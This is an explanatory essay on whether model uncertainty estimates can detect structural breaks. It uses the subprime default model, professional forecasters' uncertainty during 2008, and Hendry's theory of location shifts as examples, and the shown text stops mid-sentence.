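# Can AI Uncertainty Estimates Detect Regime Change in Deployment?

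## What is a regime change, and what counts as detecting one?

A predictive model learns from past data, and people then apply it to new cases. This works as long as the data-generating process, the real mechanism that produces the inputs and the outcomes being predicted, stays roughly the same. A regime change is a lasting change in that process after training. Many models also attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction, such as a probability or a range. Ideally, this uncertainty would rise whenever the process changed. Whether it can detect a regime change depends on the kind of change and on what counts as detection.

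### A default model and its borrowers

Subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit histories, provide a well-documented American case. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a logit model, which turns a weighted sum of characteristics into a probability, to loans issued from 1997 to 2000. The model estimated the probability of default from characteristics a lender can record: the credit score, the loan size relative to the house's value, the interest rate, the loan type, and whether the borrower had documented a job and income. The researchers then kept the weights fixed and predicted which loans issued from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years.

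The predictions were too low in every year, and the shortfall grew. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, and the average prediction was 7.8 percentage points lower, or about 6.1%. The shortfall was 14.7 points for 2005 loans and 25.5 for 2006 loans. As a control, the researchers ran a similar exercise within the early period, using a model fitted to earlier years to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was close to zero.

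Their explanation is securitization, the practice of bundling loans and selling them to investors. A lender that keeps a loan has a reason to ask, for example, whether the borrower's job is about to disappear or whether the appraiser inflated the value of the house. A lender that sells the loan has much less reason, since investors can't verify the answers and won't pay for them. So a borrower in 2005 was not the same risk as a borrower with the same file in 1999. Falling house prices also caused some of the error, at least for the 2005 and 2006 loans. About half of the error remained when the researchers refitted the model each year and also gave it the actual future path of house prices, which no real forecaster had.

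### What the model's uncertainty consists of

A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome. For one loan with the average 2004 prediction, the probabilities are 6.1% for default and 93.9% for repayment. For 1,000 such loans, the distribution is over the number of defaults. If defaults were independent, which they aren't quite, the expected number would be 61, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.061 × 0.939), or about 7.6. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Here the 90% interval runs from about 49 to 73 defaults. At the actual default rate for 2004 loans, the count would be 139.

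Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, so if a lender issues 100 intervals at the 90% level, about 90 should contain the outcome. Calibration is the more general agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 6% of loans with a predicted default probability of 6% should default. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, also require the misses to split evenly, with 5% of outcomes below a 90% interval and 5% above it. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) treats it as a property of the forecast alone, which one can measure without observing any outcomes.

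The width of the interval from 49 to 73 depends only on the predicted probability and the number of loans. A thousand loans with identical files issued in 1999 would have had the same interval.

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, which more data of the same kind would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, which more data could reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone might give even odds on both, but a dictionary would resolve only the second. In the mortgage case, uncertainty about which of two similar borrowers will fall ill next year is aleatoric for the model. Uncertainty about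 the right weights for poorly documented loans is epistemic, and the sample had only about 25,000 such loans by 2000, compared with 90,000 with full documentation.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman stress that both quantities depend on a fixed setting: the recorded inputs, the possible outcomes, the candidate models, and the distribution P that generates the data. Recording one more input may remove some of the apparent randomness, as a loan officer's private notes might have done for the default model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also defines both quantities relative to such a setting, except for randomness that belongs to physical theory itself.

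The dependence on P causes trouble here. A confidence interval for the bias of a coin narrows with each toss, and just as fast if somebody is about to swap the coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this example and conclude that once a sudden change is possible, assessing uncertainty becomes "difficult, if not impossible".

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a toy example with two regions to show that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on where the new data come from. All the training data come from region 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, every label equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and can't be inferred from region 0. A forecaster predicting in region 1 therefore faces one full bit of uncertainty. The standard measure counts all of it as epistemic, because knowing the hidden bit would remove it.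 A single example from region 1 would also remove it, but a billion more from region 0 would not reduce it at all. If a small share η of the training data did come from region 1, the number of examples needed to learn the bit would grow in proportion to 1/η.

Young's ideal forecaster reports the full bit, but only because its assumptions include a hidden bit. The default model had no variable for whether lenders were still checking. More loans from the 1990s would have made its weights more certain without improving its forecasts for 2005.

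### Input shift and concept shift

Write x for a borrower's file and y for the outcome, default or repayment. The joint distribution then splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes how common each kind of file is, and P(y|x) describes how likely a borrower with a given file is to default. A change in P(x) is an input shift, also called covariate shift or virtual drift. A change in P(y|x) is a concept shift, also called real concept drift. The names vary, and Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, found "concept shift" used both for a change in P(y|x) and for any sudden change.

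Both input shift and concept shift occur in credit scoring. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) cites rising wages as an input shift, since applicants' incomes drift away from those in the training data, and a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a concept shift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives a cleaner example of a concept shift. A factory makes two products in equal numbers, and a tenth of each are defective. It then improves one product, halving that product's defect rate. The mix of products stays the same, so a monitor that watches only the inputs would miss the change. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) notes that the two kinds of shift often occur together in practice.

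The mortgage failure looks like a concept shift, because the same file came to indicate a higher risk. But that classification depends on what the lender recorded. In Rajan and colleagues' theoretical model, each type of borrower repays at a constant rate, and only the mix of types who get loans changes. If the files had included the answers to the awkward questions, the same event would have appeared as an input shift, with new borrowers whom a lender in 1999 would have turned away. Such cases are probably common. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that concept shifts are prevalent in tabular data, and attributes this partly to variables that nobody collected.

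The split also doesn't cover inputs that were absent from the training data. If no lender made loans to a certain kind of borrower in 1999, that kind has no 1999 default rate, so there is no fact about whether the rate has changed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift, the average difference between the old and new P(y|x), can take arbitrary values once new inputs fall outside the training range. They instead match new inputs with training inputs, mostly near neighbours, and compare the outcomes in each pair. The resulting number is always well defined, but it mixes change over time with any difference that already existed between the paired inputs.

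### New regimes and returning ones

A recurring regime is a lasting state that already appears in the training data and comes back. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) gives the example of public transport, which runs in one pattern on working days and another at weekends. A year of journey data contains many examples of both. If a traffic model's intervals widen at eight in the morning, that is useful, but it happens because the training data contained large errors at that hour on many days. It is not evidence that the intervals would widen when a bridge closes for the first time.

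Webb and colleagues make a similar distinction between predictable and unpredictable drift. They regard a drift as inherently predictable if it has some constant to infer, such as the length of a seasonal cycle. The onset, duration and size of a stock market crash offer no such constant. They also use a crash as their example of an abrupt change and a recession as their example of a slower one. In a time series, an abrupt regime change at a particular date is called a structural break. Whether a recession counts as new depends on the training data, not on the recession itself. A model fitted to forty years of loans may have several recessions in its training data, whereas the default model was fitted to four years, all with little securitization.

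### Three senses of detection

If a lender had used the frozen default model from 2001, a rise in the model's uncertainty could have meant very different things depending on when it happened.

Anticipation means that uncertainty rises before the process changes. For example, the model would have widened its ranges around 2000 because the record already showed signs of trouble. People tend to want this from a forecaster, but US professional forecasters failed to provide it around 2008, when their stated uncertainty about growth stayed flat.

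Reaction to inputs means that uncertainty rises when unfamiliar cases arrive. A surge of applications without proof of income could have triggered this reaction the same day, without any observed defaults. However, reaction to inputs can only detect changes that affect the inputs, and some changes provably do not.

A model that learns from its errors becomes more uncertain only after outcomes show that its predictions were wrong, which can take two years for a mortgage. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the value of securities built on such loans had collapsed. Rajan and colleagues also refitted their model each year on all earlier loans, which cut the error from 14.7 points to 8.3 for 2005 loans and from 25.5 to 15.1 for 2006 loans. These results overstate the improvement possible at the time,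 because the two-year outcomes of loans issued in late 2004 weren't available until late 2006.

### What a fair test needs

A detector is a classifier with two outputs, change and no change, so a test of one has to include periods of both kinds. The stable periods supply a baseline, without which an uncertainty score that is always high would appear to detect every crisis. Rajan and colleagues' control test on 1999 and 2000 loans provides this baseline for the default model. The baseline should also account for variance that follows mechanically from the forecast. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which roughly doubles as p rises from 6.1% to 13.9%. A model that merely predicts more defaults will therefore show more uncertainty, even if its formula still works.

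The stable periods can also be used to measure the false alarm rate. Two samples from an unchanged process never look identical, so Lu and colleagues hold that a measure of difference is meaningless for detection without a significance test. Even with such a test, a daily check at the 5% level produces about eighteen false alarms a year. Bayram and colleagues point out that detectors that monitor only the inputs have another problem, because many input shifts don't harm the predictions.

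Detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, so a short delay means little without the false alarm rate.

The obvious alternative to an uncertainty score is to monitor the model's errors. In the mortgage case, this takes surprisingly little data. With a predicted default rate of 6.1% and a true one of 13.9%, about 85 loans with known outcomes are enough, on average, to put the observed rate three standard errors above the prediction. But those outcomes take up to two years to arrive, and an uncertainty score could be very useful during that wait. Where outcomes arrive within minutes, as they do in traffic forecasting, an uncertainty score has to beat error monitoring, which is fast and uses few resources.

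Accuracy is a poor substitute for these measurements. Researchers often judge a detector by replacing the model at each alarm and checking whether predictions improve. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* shows that even a detector that detects no change can improve accuracy in this set-up.

### Why average calibration is not enough

Suppose a model makes 200 monthly forecasts with 90% intervals, and a break occurs after month 180. Before the break, the intervals are slightly too wide and contain 171 of the 180 outcomes, or 95%. After the break, when a warning is needed, they contain only 9 of 20. Total coverage is still 180 out of 200, exactly 90%. Allen and colleagues describe the general weakness that errors in different circumstances can cancel, so average coverage can be correct even when the intervals clearly fail in some circumstances.

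An interval that can never widen can still pass a stricter test of calibration. Allen and colleagues define auto-calibration, which requires the right coverage among all the occasions on which the forecaster issued the same interval. A forecaster who always issues the same interval has only one such group, so for a continuous outcome the strict test reduces to the weak one, which a constant interval can pass. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) gives a weather example in which a forecast from long-run averages and an ideal forecast from current conditions are equally well calibrated and differ only in the information they use.

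Intervals can also fail every coverage test and still make a good alarm, for example if they are always half as wide as they should be but reliably double in width at a break.

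## Did professional forecasters become more uncertain in 2008?

Forecasters' stated uncertainty about US growth stayed roughly flat through the US recession of December 2007 to June 2009, but uncertainty in European surveys rose. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 can serve as a test because these surveys began long before it. US forecasters have given probabilities for real growth since 1981, and comparable surveys started in the United Kingdom in 1996 and in the euro area in 1999. The US series also contains large jumps that come from the questionnaire and have little to do with the economy.

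### From a histogram to a standard deviation

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has about 40 respondents each quarter. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) describes how it works. Respondents give point forecasts (single best guesses) for many variables. For a few variables, including real growth this year and next, they also divide 100% probability among a set of ranges, or bins. Most respondents to a special survey said they use a computer model and then adjust its output by judgment.

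Suppose a respondent assigns a 20% probability to growth between 1% and 2%, 60% to growth between 2% and 3%, and 20% to growth between 3% and 4%. The simplest way to get a standard deviation is to place each probability at the midpoint of its bin. The mean is 2.5%, the variance is 0.2 × 1² + 0.6 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.4, and the standard deviation is about 0.63 percentage points.

Many researchers fit a smooth curve instead. In *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, Knüppel and Pavlova (2026) fit a normal distribution when a respondent uses three or more bins and a triangular one otherwise. If a respondent puts everything in one bin of width w, the triangle has a standard deviation of w/√24, or about 0.2 points for a one-point bin. So even a respondent who is completely sure of the answer is assigned some uncertainty, and the amount depends on the questionnaire's bin widths. Knüppel and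 Pavlova also assume that the outermost bins, which have no outer limit, are each twice as wide as their neighbour.

To summarise a whole survey, researchers can average the respondents' variances, or they can average the histograms first and then measure the spread of the result. The two methods give different answers:

variance of the averaged histogram = average individual variance + variance of the individual means

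The last term is forecaster disagreement, which can widen the averaged histogram even when no forecaster has become less certain. If two forecasters both expect 2% growth, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, their averaged histogram has a variance of 1. Suppose that a quarter later one expects 4% and the other 0%, each still with a standard deviation of 1 point. Disagreement adds 4 to the variance, so the standard deviation of the averaged histogram rises from 1 to √5, or about 2.2.

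Ex ante uncertainty, the spread a forecaster states before the outcome, is measured here by the average individual variance (or its square root). Disagreement among forecasters is a poor substitute. *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty* (Rich, Song and Tracy, 2012) found that disagreement explained at most 20% of the variation in uncertainty in the European Central Bank's survey.

### How bin widths move the US series

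The survey's organisers have changed the bins several times. For growth, most bins were 2 percentage points wide until the end of 1991 and 1 point wide from 1992 to early 2020. In the second quarter of 2020 they widened the growth bins, some of them to 6 points. For inflation in the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything in GDP, they halved the bin widths in 1992 and again in 2014. Knüppel and Pavlova found four large changes in measured uncertainty across the two series, and all four coincided with changes in bin width.

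The 2014 change to the bins works as a natural experiment. Measured uncertainty about the GDP deflator dropped immediately, though actual inflation did not become noticeably steadier around then. The same forecasters also fill in histograms for two measures of core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices. The bins for these didn't change, and uncertainty about them showed no break in 2014.

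The researchers estimated from this drop that the elasticity of the measured standard deviation with respect to bin width was 0.56, using surveys from 2010 to 2019. Halving the bin width therefore multiplies the measured standard deviation by 0.5^0.56, or 0.68, a fall of about a third. The elasticity would be 0 if forecasters had a distribution in mind and reported it accurately whatever the bin width, and 1 if they always filled the same number of bins regardless of width. After the 2014 halving, forecasters used five bins on average, up from four, whereas accurate reporting would have required eight. Separate estimates for 46 forecasters average 0.64 and have a single peak, so the result doesn't come from mixing two groups with opposite habits.

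Knüppel and Pavlova then used the elasticity to put all the surveys on the same scale. The sharp drop in growth uncertainty in 1992 disappears from the adjusted series, which is a useful check on the method because the elasticity came from data on a different variable two decades later. Adjusted growth uncertainty is roughly constant until the late 1990s and slightly higher afterwards. The pandemic is the only recession with clearly higher growth uncertainty, and even then the rise is much smaller than in the raw data.

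Knüppel and Pavlova write that every recession except the pandemic one "would be very difficult to spot" in these series, even though economists mostly treat the link between recessions and high uncertainty as an established fact. They do note that uncertainty about the GDP deflator was relatively high around the 2007–2008 crisis, but not high enough to make the recession stand out.

### Could the questionnaire have hidden a rise?

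The growth bins kept the same width from 1992 to early 2020, so a change in width can't explain why growth uncertainty was flat in 2008. But fixed bins may still make a rise in uncertainty look smaller, because forecasters who are used to filling four bins may keep filling about four when they become less certain.

The elasticity gives a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose the number of bins forecasters fill depends only on how wide their real uncertainty is relative to a bin. Doubling their uncertainty then has the same effect on the number of bins as halving the bin width, which raised the spread, counted in bins, by a factor of about 1.36. With the bin width fixed, a doubling of real uncertainty would therefore appear as a rise of about 36% in the reported spread. Knüppel and Pavlova don't draw this inference from their estimate themselves.

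A rise of 36% should still be visible in the averages reported in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty* (Clements, 2012). In first-quarter surveys, the average stated standard deviation for next year's growth was 1.01 points including surveys from 2007 on and 1.03 excluding them, which implies an average of about 0.86 for the first-quarter surveys of 2007, 2008 and 2009. The 1.03 average includes surveys from the 1980s, which used 2-point bins. Correcting for those bins with the 0.56 elasticity lowers it to about 0.88, so stated uncertainty was about the same before and during the crisis. Rounding in the published averages could move the crisis figure by 0.08 in either direction, but a doubling of real uncertainty would have raised it to about 1.2.

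The same calculation for fourth-quarter surveys, which include the one after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, gives about 0.80 during the crisis and 0.75 before it, a difference within the rounding error. The quarterly series has no spike large enough to make the recession easy to spot, so averaging over three surveys does not conceal one.

Open-ended bins are another possible explanation. When forecasters put most of their probability in one, the measured spread depends on where the researcher assumes the bin ends. Knüppel and Pavlova think this may have masked high uncertainty on some occasions, such as for US inflation in 2022. For growth in 2008, it could matter only once forecasters already expected a deep recession. The questionnaire may therefore have hidden a modest rise in uncertainty about US growth, but probably not a large one.

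### The euro area and the United Kingdom

The European Central Bank's survey has slightly fewer than 60 respondents and a steadier design. Its bins kept the same width from 1999 to 2011, the years Rich and colleagues studied, and its main forecasts always have the same horizons: one year ahead, and the year after that. The published version of the study, also titled *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty* (Abel, Rich and colleagues, 2016), found that uncertainty about growth, inflation and unemployment had increased at every horizon since 2007.

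According to the working paper, uncertainty about inflation was fairly stable until the middle of 2007 and then rose steadily until the data end in 2011. Uncertainty about growth also started to rise around 2007. Euro-area output peaked in the first quarter of 2008, so the rise began before output fell and continued through the fall and the debt crisis that followed.

An early rise like this is weak evidence that forecasters anticipated the downturn. Banks had already become reluctant to lend to each other in August 2007, so forecasters had bad news to react to before output fell. The increase was also gradual, without a jump to signal when to act. Growth uncertainty had also risen briefly between 2002 and 2004, when the euro area grew slowly but avoided a recession, so an alarm sensitive enough to go off in 2007 might well have gone off then too.

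In the first quarter of 2009, near the bottom of the recession, measured uncertainty about euro-area growth over the coming year suddenly fell. The lowest bin at the time was growth of −1% or less. Respondents put over 60% of their probability there and over 90% in the lowest three bins. A forecaster who expected growth of −4% with a standard deviation of 2 points would put about 93% of the probability in the lowest bin, so the histogram would look almost certain even though the forecaster was very unsure. Disagreement among the point forecasts, which had no such limit, spiked in the same survey. Rich and colleagues dropped this survey from their analysis of one-year growth forecasts, and the bank added ten lower bins the next quarter.

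The Bank of England's survey is smaller, with typically just over twenty responses per question, and covers growth and inflation one, two and three years ahead. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2014), in *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters' Uncertainty*, found that uncertainty changed little in the first two years of their data, which start in May 2006. It then rose for both variables at all three horizons, and the median forecaster's uncertainty reached a local peak in February 2009. UK output had been falling since the second quarter of 2008, so the rise came during the collapse. The researchers link the rise to the spreading crisis and to the Bank's interest rate cuts, which totalled 3 percentage points between the November and February surveys. Disagreement among forecasters rose proportionately more than uncertainty.

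The UK survey also changed its bins around the time uncertainty peaked. By August 2008, respondents were putting 38% of their probability for growth one year ahead in the lowest bin, which covered everything below 1%. The survey's managers split this bin for the November survey and again for February 2009, when they also split the lowest inflation bin. The new bins gave pessimistic forecasters more room to spread their answers. They stayed in place afterwards, so they can't explain why uncertainty fell from its peak, but they could explain part of the lasting increase that some of the UK series show after February 2009.

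### Stated uncertainty against actual errors

Ex post uncertainty is the size of the forecast errors, measured once the outcomes are known. Clements compared it with stated uncertainty for US growth in each year from 1983 to 2010. The table gives the errors of the average point forecast. Its last column gives the coverage of individual forecasters' 90% intervals, which are centred on their own point forecasts.

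| Quarters ahead | Stated standard deviation | Standard deviation of errors | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 61% |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.39 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 95% |

Forecasters were overconfident at horizons beyond a year and underconfident within the year. Their stated uncertainty falls as the year goes on, but much too slowly. Clements suggests that they may not realise how much of the year's growth is already settled. Growth between two calendar years is roughly a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates, with weights proportional to 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. By the fourth-quarter survey, forecasters already know six of the seven, and the missing one has the smallest weight. If quarterly growth rates were independent and equally variable, the remaining standard deviation would be 1/√44 of its original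 size, or 15%. The errors shrank to 18% of their original size, but stated uncertainty shrank only to 46%.

At the longest horizon, eight quarters ahead, much of the overconfidence comes from the crisis. Leaving out the surveys from 2007 on lowers the standard deviation of the errors from 1.60 to 1.21 but barely changes stated uncertainty. By the same subtraction as before, the average forecast in the three crisis surveys had a root-mean-square error of about 3.2 points, compared with a stated standard deviation of about 0.86. At horizons within the year, leaving out the crisis changes almost nothing, and forecasters remain underconfident.

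Clements and Galvão (2017), in *Model and survey estimates of the term structure of US macroeconomic uncertainty*, extended the comparison to 2014 and again found that forecasters stated too little uncertainty about growth more than a year ahead and too much within a year. For inflation, the two measures were fairly close more than a year ahead. The paper's statistical models, which used only data available to the forecasters at the time, gave lower uncertainty than the forecasters did within a year, and slightly too little one and two quarters ahead.

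Clements also found little evidence that forecasters who stated less uncertainty made smaller errors. For inflation at longer horizons, the more confident forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

Clark, McCracken and Mertens (2018), in *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors*, estimated uncertainty from past errors in the same US survey's point forecasts instead of from its histograms. Errors at different horizons overlap, because a forecaster who misses a recession misses it in several forecasts at once. So the researchers split each error into the quarterly revisions of the forecast plus a final error in the quarter itself, and let the variance of these components change over time. The resulting uncertainty tends to rise temporarily in recessions, and it rose most sharply in 2007–2009. Over the period since 1969, its highest values are typically three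 to four times its lowest.

These estimates are useful, but they rise only after forecasters have made large errors or revisions, so they can't give advance warning. The versions computed with only the data available at the time respond to recessions with a little delay. Coverage is good on average. Intervals of one standard deviation should contain 68% of outcomes, and for growth these contained 68% to 76%, depending on the horizon. Intervals from a simple 60-quarter window of past errors were too wide, containing 78% to 80%.

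Some forecasters appear to learn from their errors in this way. In workshop slides on the Bank of England survey, also titled *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters' Uncertainty*, Wallis, Boero and Smith related each regular respondent's stated uncertainty about inflation to the size of that person's errors over the previous four quarters. The relationship was positive for 16 of the 17 respondents, with 8 of those results statistically significant, and negative for the other. In the euro area, Rich and colleagues found no correspondence between uncertainty and accuracy, and Knüppel and Pavlova found hardly any in the United States.

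### How flat was 2008?

| Survey and variable | Horizon | Stated uncertainty | Timing relative to the fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, growth | This year and next year | Flat | No visible rise |
| US, GDP-deflator inflation | This year and next year | Relatively high, but hard to spot | Around the recession |
| Euro area, growth and inflation | One year ahead and the year after | Rose gradually | Began before, continued during and after |
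| UK, growth and inflation | One, two and three years ahead | Rose to a local peak | During |

Stated uncertainty about US growth can fairly be called flat in 2008, although the questionnaire may have hidden a modest rise. The same isn't true of Europe. The flatness mattered most for forecasts of the next calendar year, where the US intervals were already too narrow and the crisis errors were several times the stated standard deviation. For the current year, forecasters had been stating more uncertainty than their errors warranted, so they had some margin when the crisis came. The flat US figures don't prove that forecasters were careless, since a sound statistical model can also miss a structural break and leave its intervals unchanged.

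## Why can a sound forecasting model miss a break and keep its intervals unchanged?

The width of a forecasting model's prediction intervals usually depends on the size of its past errors. A structural break shifts new outcomes but doesn't change those past errors, so the intervals keep their width even as outcomes fall outside them. The econometricians David Hendry and Michael Clements, who have worked on the theory of this failure since the early 1990s, attribute most of it to location shifts, which are structural breaks in the long-run mean of a series.

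### A shift in the mean, worked through

Take a series that tends to return to a long-run mean m, such as a country's growth rate:

y(t) = m + r(y(t−1) − m) + e(t)

The number r, between 0 and 1, is the share of last period's gap from the mean m that carries over into this period. The random error e(t) has mean zero and standard deviation σ. The best one-step forecast is m + r(y(t−1) − m), which misses only by e(t). If the errors are normal, the 90% interval extends 1.645σ on either side of the forecast.

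Now suppose the long-run mean shifts to m* while the model still uses m. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

error = (1 − r)(m* − m) + e(t)

The first term appears in every one-step error from then on. The stated standard deviation is still σ, because it never depended on m.

With r = 0.5, m = 2, m* = −2 and σ = 1, the average error is 0.5 × (−4) = −2. The 90% interval then contains only about 36% of outcomes. If the series was at its old mean when the break came, the averages develop like this:

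| Periods after the break | Average outcome | Average forecast | Average error | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1.75 | 0.25 | −2 | 1 |
| Many | −2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The forecasts fall because each one starts from the latest outcome. But each one also moves halfway back to the old mean of 2, so the model keeps predicting a recovery that doesn't happen.

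Coverage is worse for longer forecasts. At h steps ahead the average error is (1 − r^h)(m* − m), which is −3 at two steps and −3.75 at four, but the model's forecast standard deviation grows only to 1.12 and 1.15. Coverage therefore drops to about 15% and 5%. Similarly, the crisis did the most harm to the US growth forecasts described earlier at the longest horizon.

The intervals can widen slightly if the model also allows for uncertainty about its coefficients. A formula in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Hendry, 2008) implies that uncertainty about r adds roughly (1 − r²)(y(t−1) − m)²/T to the variance, where T is the number of training observations. Once the series has settled around −2, it is about 4 from the old mean. With 100 training observations, the extra variance is 0.75 × 16/100 = 0.12. This widening is a reaction to unfamiliar inputs, but it raises the standard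 deviation only from 1 to 1.06 and coverage from 36% to about 40%.

Retraining on all the data helps slowly because the old observations outnumber the new ones. If r stays at 0.5 and the forecaster re-estimates the mean from 100 observations before the break and 10 after it, the average error shrinks only from −2 to about −1.8.

### Where forecast errors come from

Hendry's taxonomy splits a forecast error into eight parts. It covers many variables and any horizon, but for one variable forecast one step ahead it reduces to the table below. In the table, y is the latest outcome, an asterisk marks a value after the break, and r′ and m′ are the values the model's estimates would converge to with unlimited data from the old process.

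| Source of error | Contribution | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The slope changes from r to r* | (r* − r)(y − m) | Zero |
| The long-run mean changes from m to m* | (1 − r*)(m* − m) | Not zero |
| The model has the wrong slope | (r − r′)(y − m) | Zero |
| The model has the wrong long-run mean | (1 − r′)(m − m′) | Not zero |
| Sampling error in the estimated slope | Larger when y is far from the mean | About zero |
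| Sampling error in the estimated mean | −(1 − r′) × sampling error | About zero |
| Mismeasured latest outcome | About −r′ × measurement error | Zero if measurement errors average out |
| New random error | e | Zero |

The averages apply at the moment of the break, when y is still at its old mean on average. Only the effects in the two rows about the long-run mean bias forecasts, while the others just make the errors more variable.

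A wrong model can have correct intervals, provided the process doesn't change. Hendry shows that leaving out a relevant variable makes forecasts less accurate without biasing them. The missing variable also made the errors larger in the training data, so the intervals are already wide enough. An accurate model has narrower intervals, so a smaller shift in the mean can push outcomes outside them.

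Changes in the slope do much less harm if the mean stays the same. In the example, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 while the mean stays at 2 lowers coverage of the 90% intervals to about 86% at first and 77% eventually. However, if the process is y(t) = c + r·y(t−1) + e(t) with a fixed c, changing r also moves the long-run mean, which is c/(1 − r). With c = 1, raising r from 0.5 to 0.75 moves the mean from 2 to 4, which is a location shift.

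*Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) gives a reason to expect large errors in economic forecasts. Many economic models forecast growth rates partly from how far a long-run relationship, such as the ratio of consumption to income, is from its mean. That mean can be large compared with a growth rate, so even a modest shift in it can cause an error larger than the growth rate itself. These shifts are also the easiest breaks to find afterwards, because the errors they cause keep the same sign. A change in the slope may have little effect on the forecasts.

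*Forecasting with Breaks* (Clements and Hendry, 2006) extends the taxonomy to models of the variance, whose long-run level can also shift. One common type, the ARCH model, bases next period's variance on recent squared errors. In the example, such a model would widen its intervals in response to the first large miss, but they would still have the wrong centre.

### Why the best forecast stops being the best

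Textbooks recommend forecasting with the conditional expectation, the average outcome given everything known today, because no other forecast has a smaller mean squared error. The usual proof that this forecast is unbiased starts by writing next period's outcome as its conditional expectation plus a remainder v. Taking the expectation of both sides given today's information then shows that the expected remainder is zero.

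Hendry and Mizon (2014), in *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting*, object that this proof takes the expectation over today's distribution, while the outcome will come from tomorrow's. If the mean is μ(t) today and μ(t+1) tomorrow, today's expectation misses by μ(t+1) − μ(t) on average. In the running example, the expected remainder is 0 under the old distribution and −2 under the new one. The stated variance is also calculated from today's distribution, so it has the same limitation.

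They separate three kinds of unpredictability. Intrinsic unpredictability is the ordinary randomness of a known distribution, like the roll of a die. Instance unpredictability comes from fat-tailed distributions, where extreme values have a known probability but nobody can tell when one will occur or how large it will be. Extrinsic unpredictability comes from unanticipated shifts in the distribution. A correct model can include ordinary randomness and fat tails in its intervals, but an unanticipated shift makes its stated probabilities wrong.

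A fat-tailed distribution is a poor substitute for a model of shifts because it produces occasional extreme values, while a location shift produces a run of them. By Chebyshev's inequality, a value at least ten standard deviations from the mean has a probability of at most 1 in 100 in any distribution with a finite variance. Two such values in a row, if independent, have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, but after a large location shift, values that far from the old mean are typical.

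Forecasters who lack information about a coming shift can be badly biased. Hendry and Mizon explain why this doesn't contradict the theorem that using less information makes a forecast less accurate but leaves it unbiased. The theorem assumes that forecasters know the distribution that will generate the outcome, and these forecasters don't.

Hendry and Mizon therefore argue that relying on conditional expectations isn't rational when unanticipated shifts are possible. That conclusion is open to challenge, since a forecaster could assign probabilities to possible shifts and include them in the expectation, although good probabilities would be hard to find.

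### Building future breaks into the forecast

*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004; final version 2006) estimates the probabilities of future breaks from past ones. In each period, its model either stays in the current regime or moves to a new one. Each regime has its own mean, slope and error variance, and a common distribution describes how these vary across regimes. To forecast, the model simulates futures with no break, one break, two breaks and so on, drawing each new regime's parameters from that distribution. It then averages the results, weighted by their probabilities.

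The researchers applied this to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They fitted the model to monthly data from July 1947 to December 1997 and found six breaks. They then forecast each of the next 60 months from that single starting point. The root-mean-square error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole sample without breaks and 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years.

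The intervals improved as well. Interest rates fell sharply after 2000, probably because of another break. In 2001 and 2002, two thirds of the outcomes fell below the 5th percentile or above the 95th of the forecasts that assumed no new break. None fell outside that range for the forecasts that allowed for one. All 60 forecasts start from the same month, so this is essentially one episode.

The method helps most at long horizons. Six breaks in about fifty years is roughly a 1% chance of a new break each month, which adds up to a 45% chance of at least one in the next five years. The extra uncertainty therefore depends on the forecast horizon, and a wide interval for 2001 made in 1997 does not indicate that a break is close.

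The running example shows how little this adds at one step. Suppose each period has a 2% chance of a shift in the long-run mean, and the size of the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4. Only the fraction 1 − r of a shift reaches the next outcome, so the variance of the forecast error is

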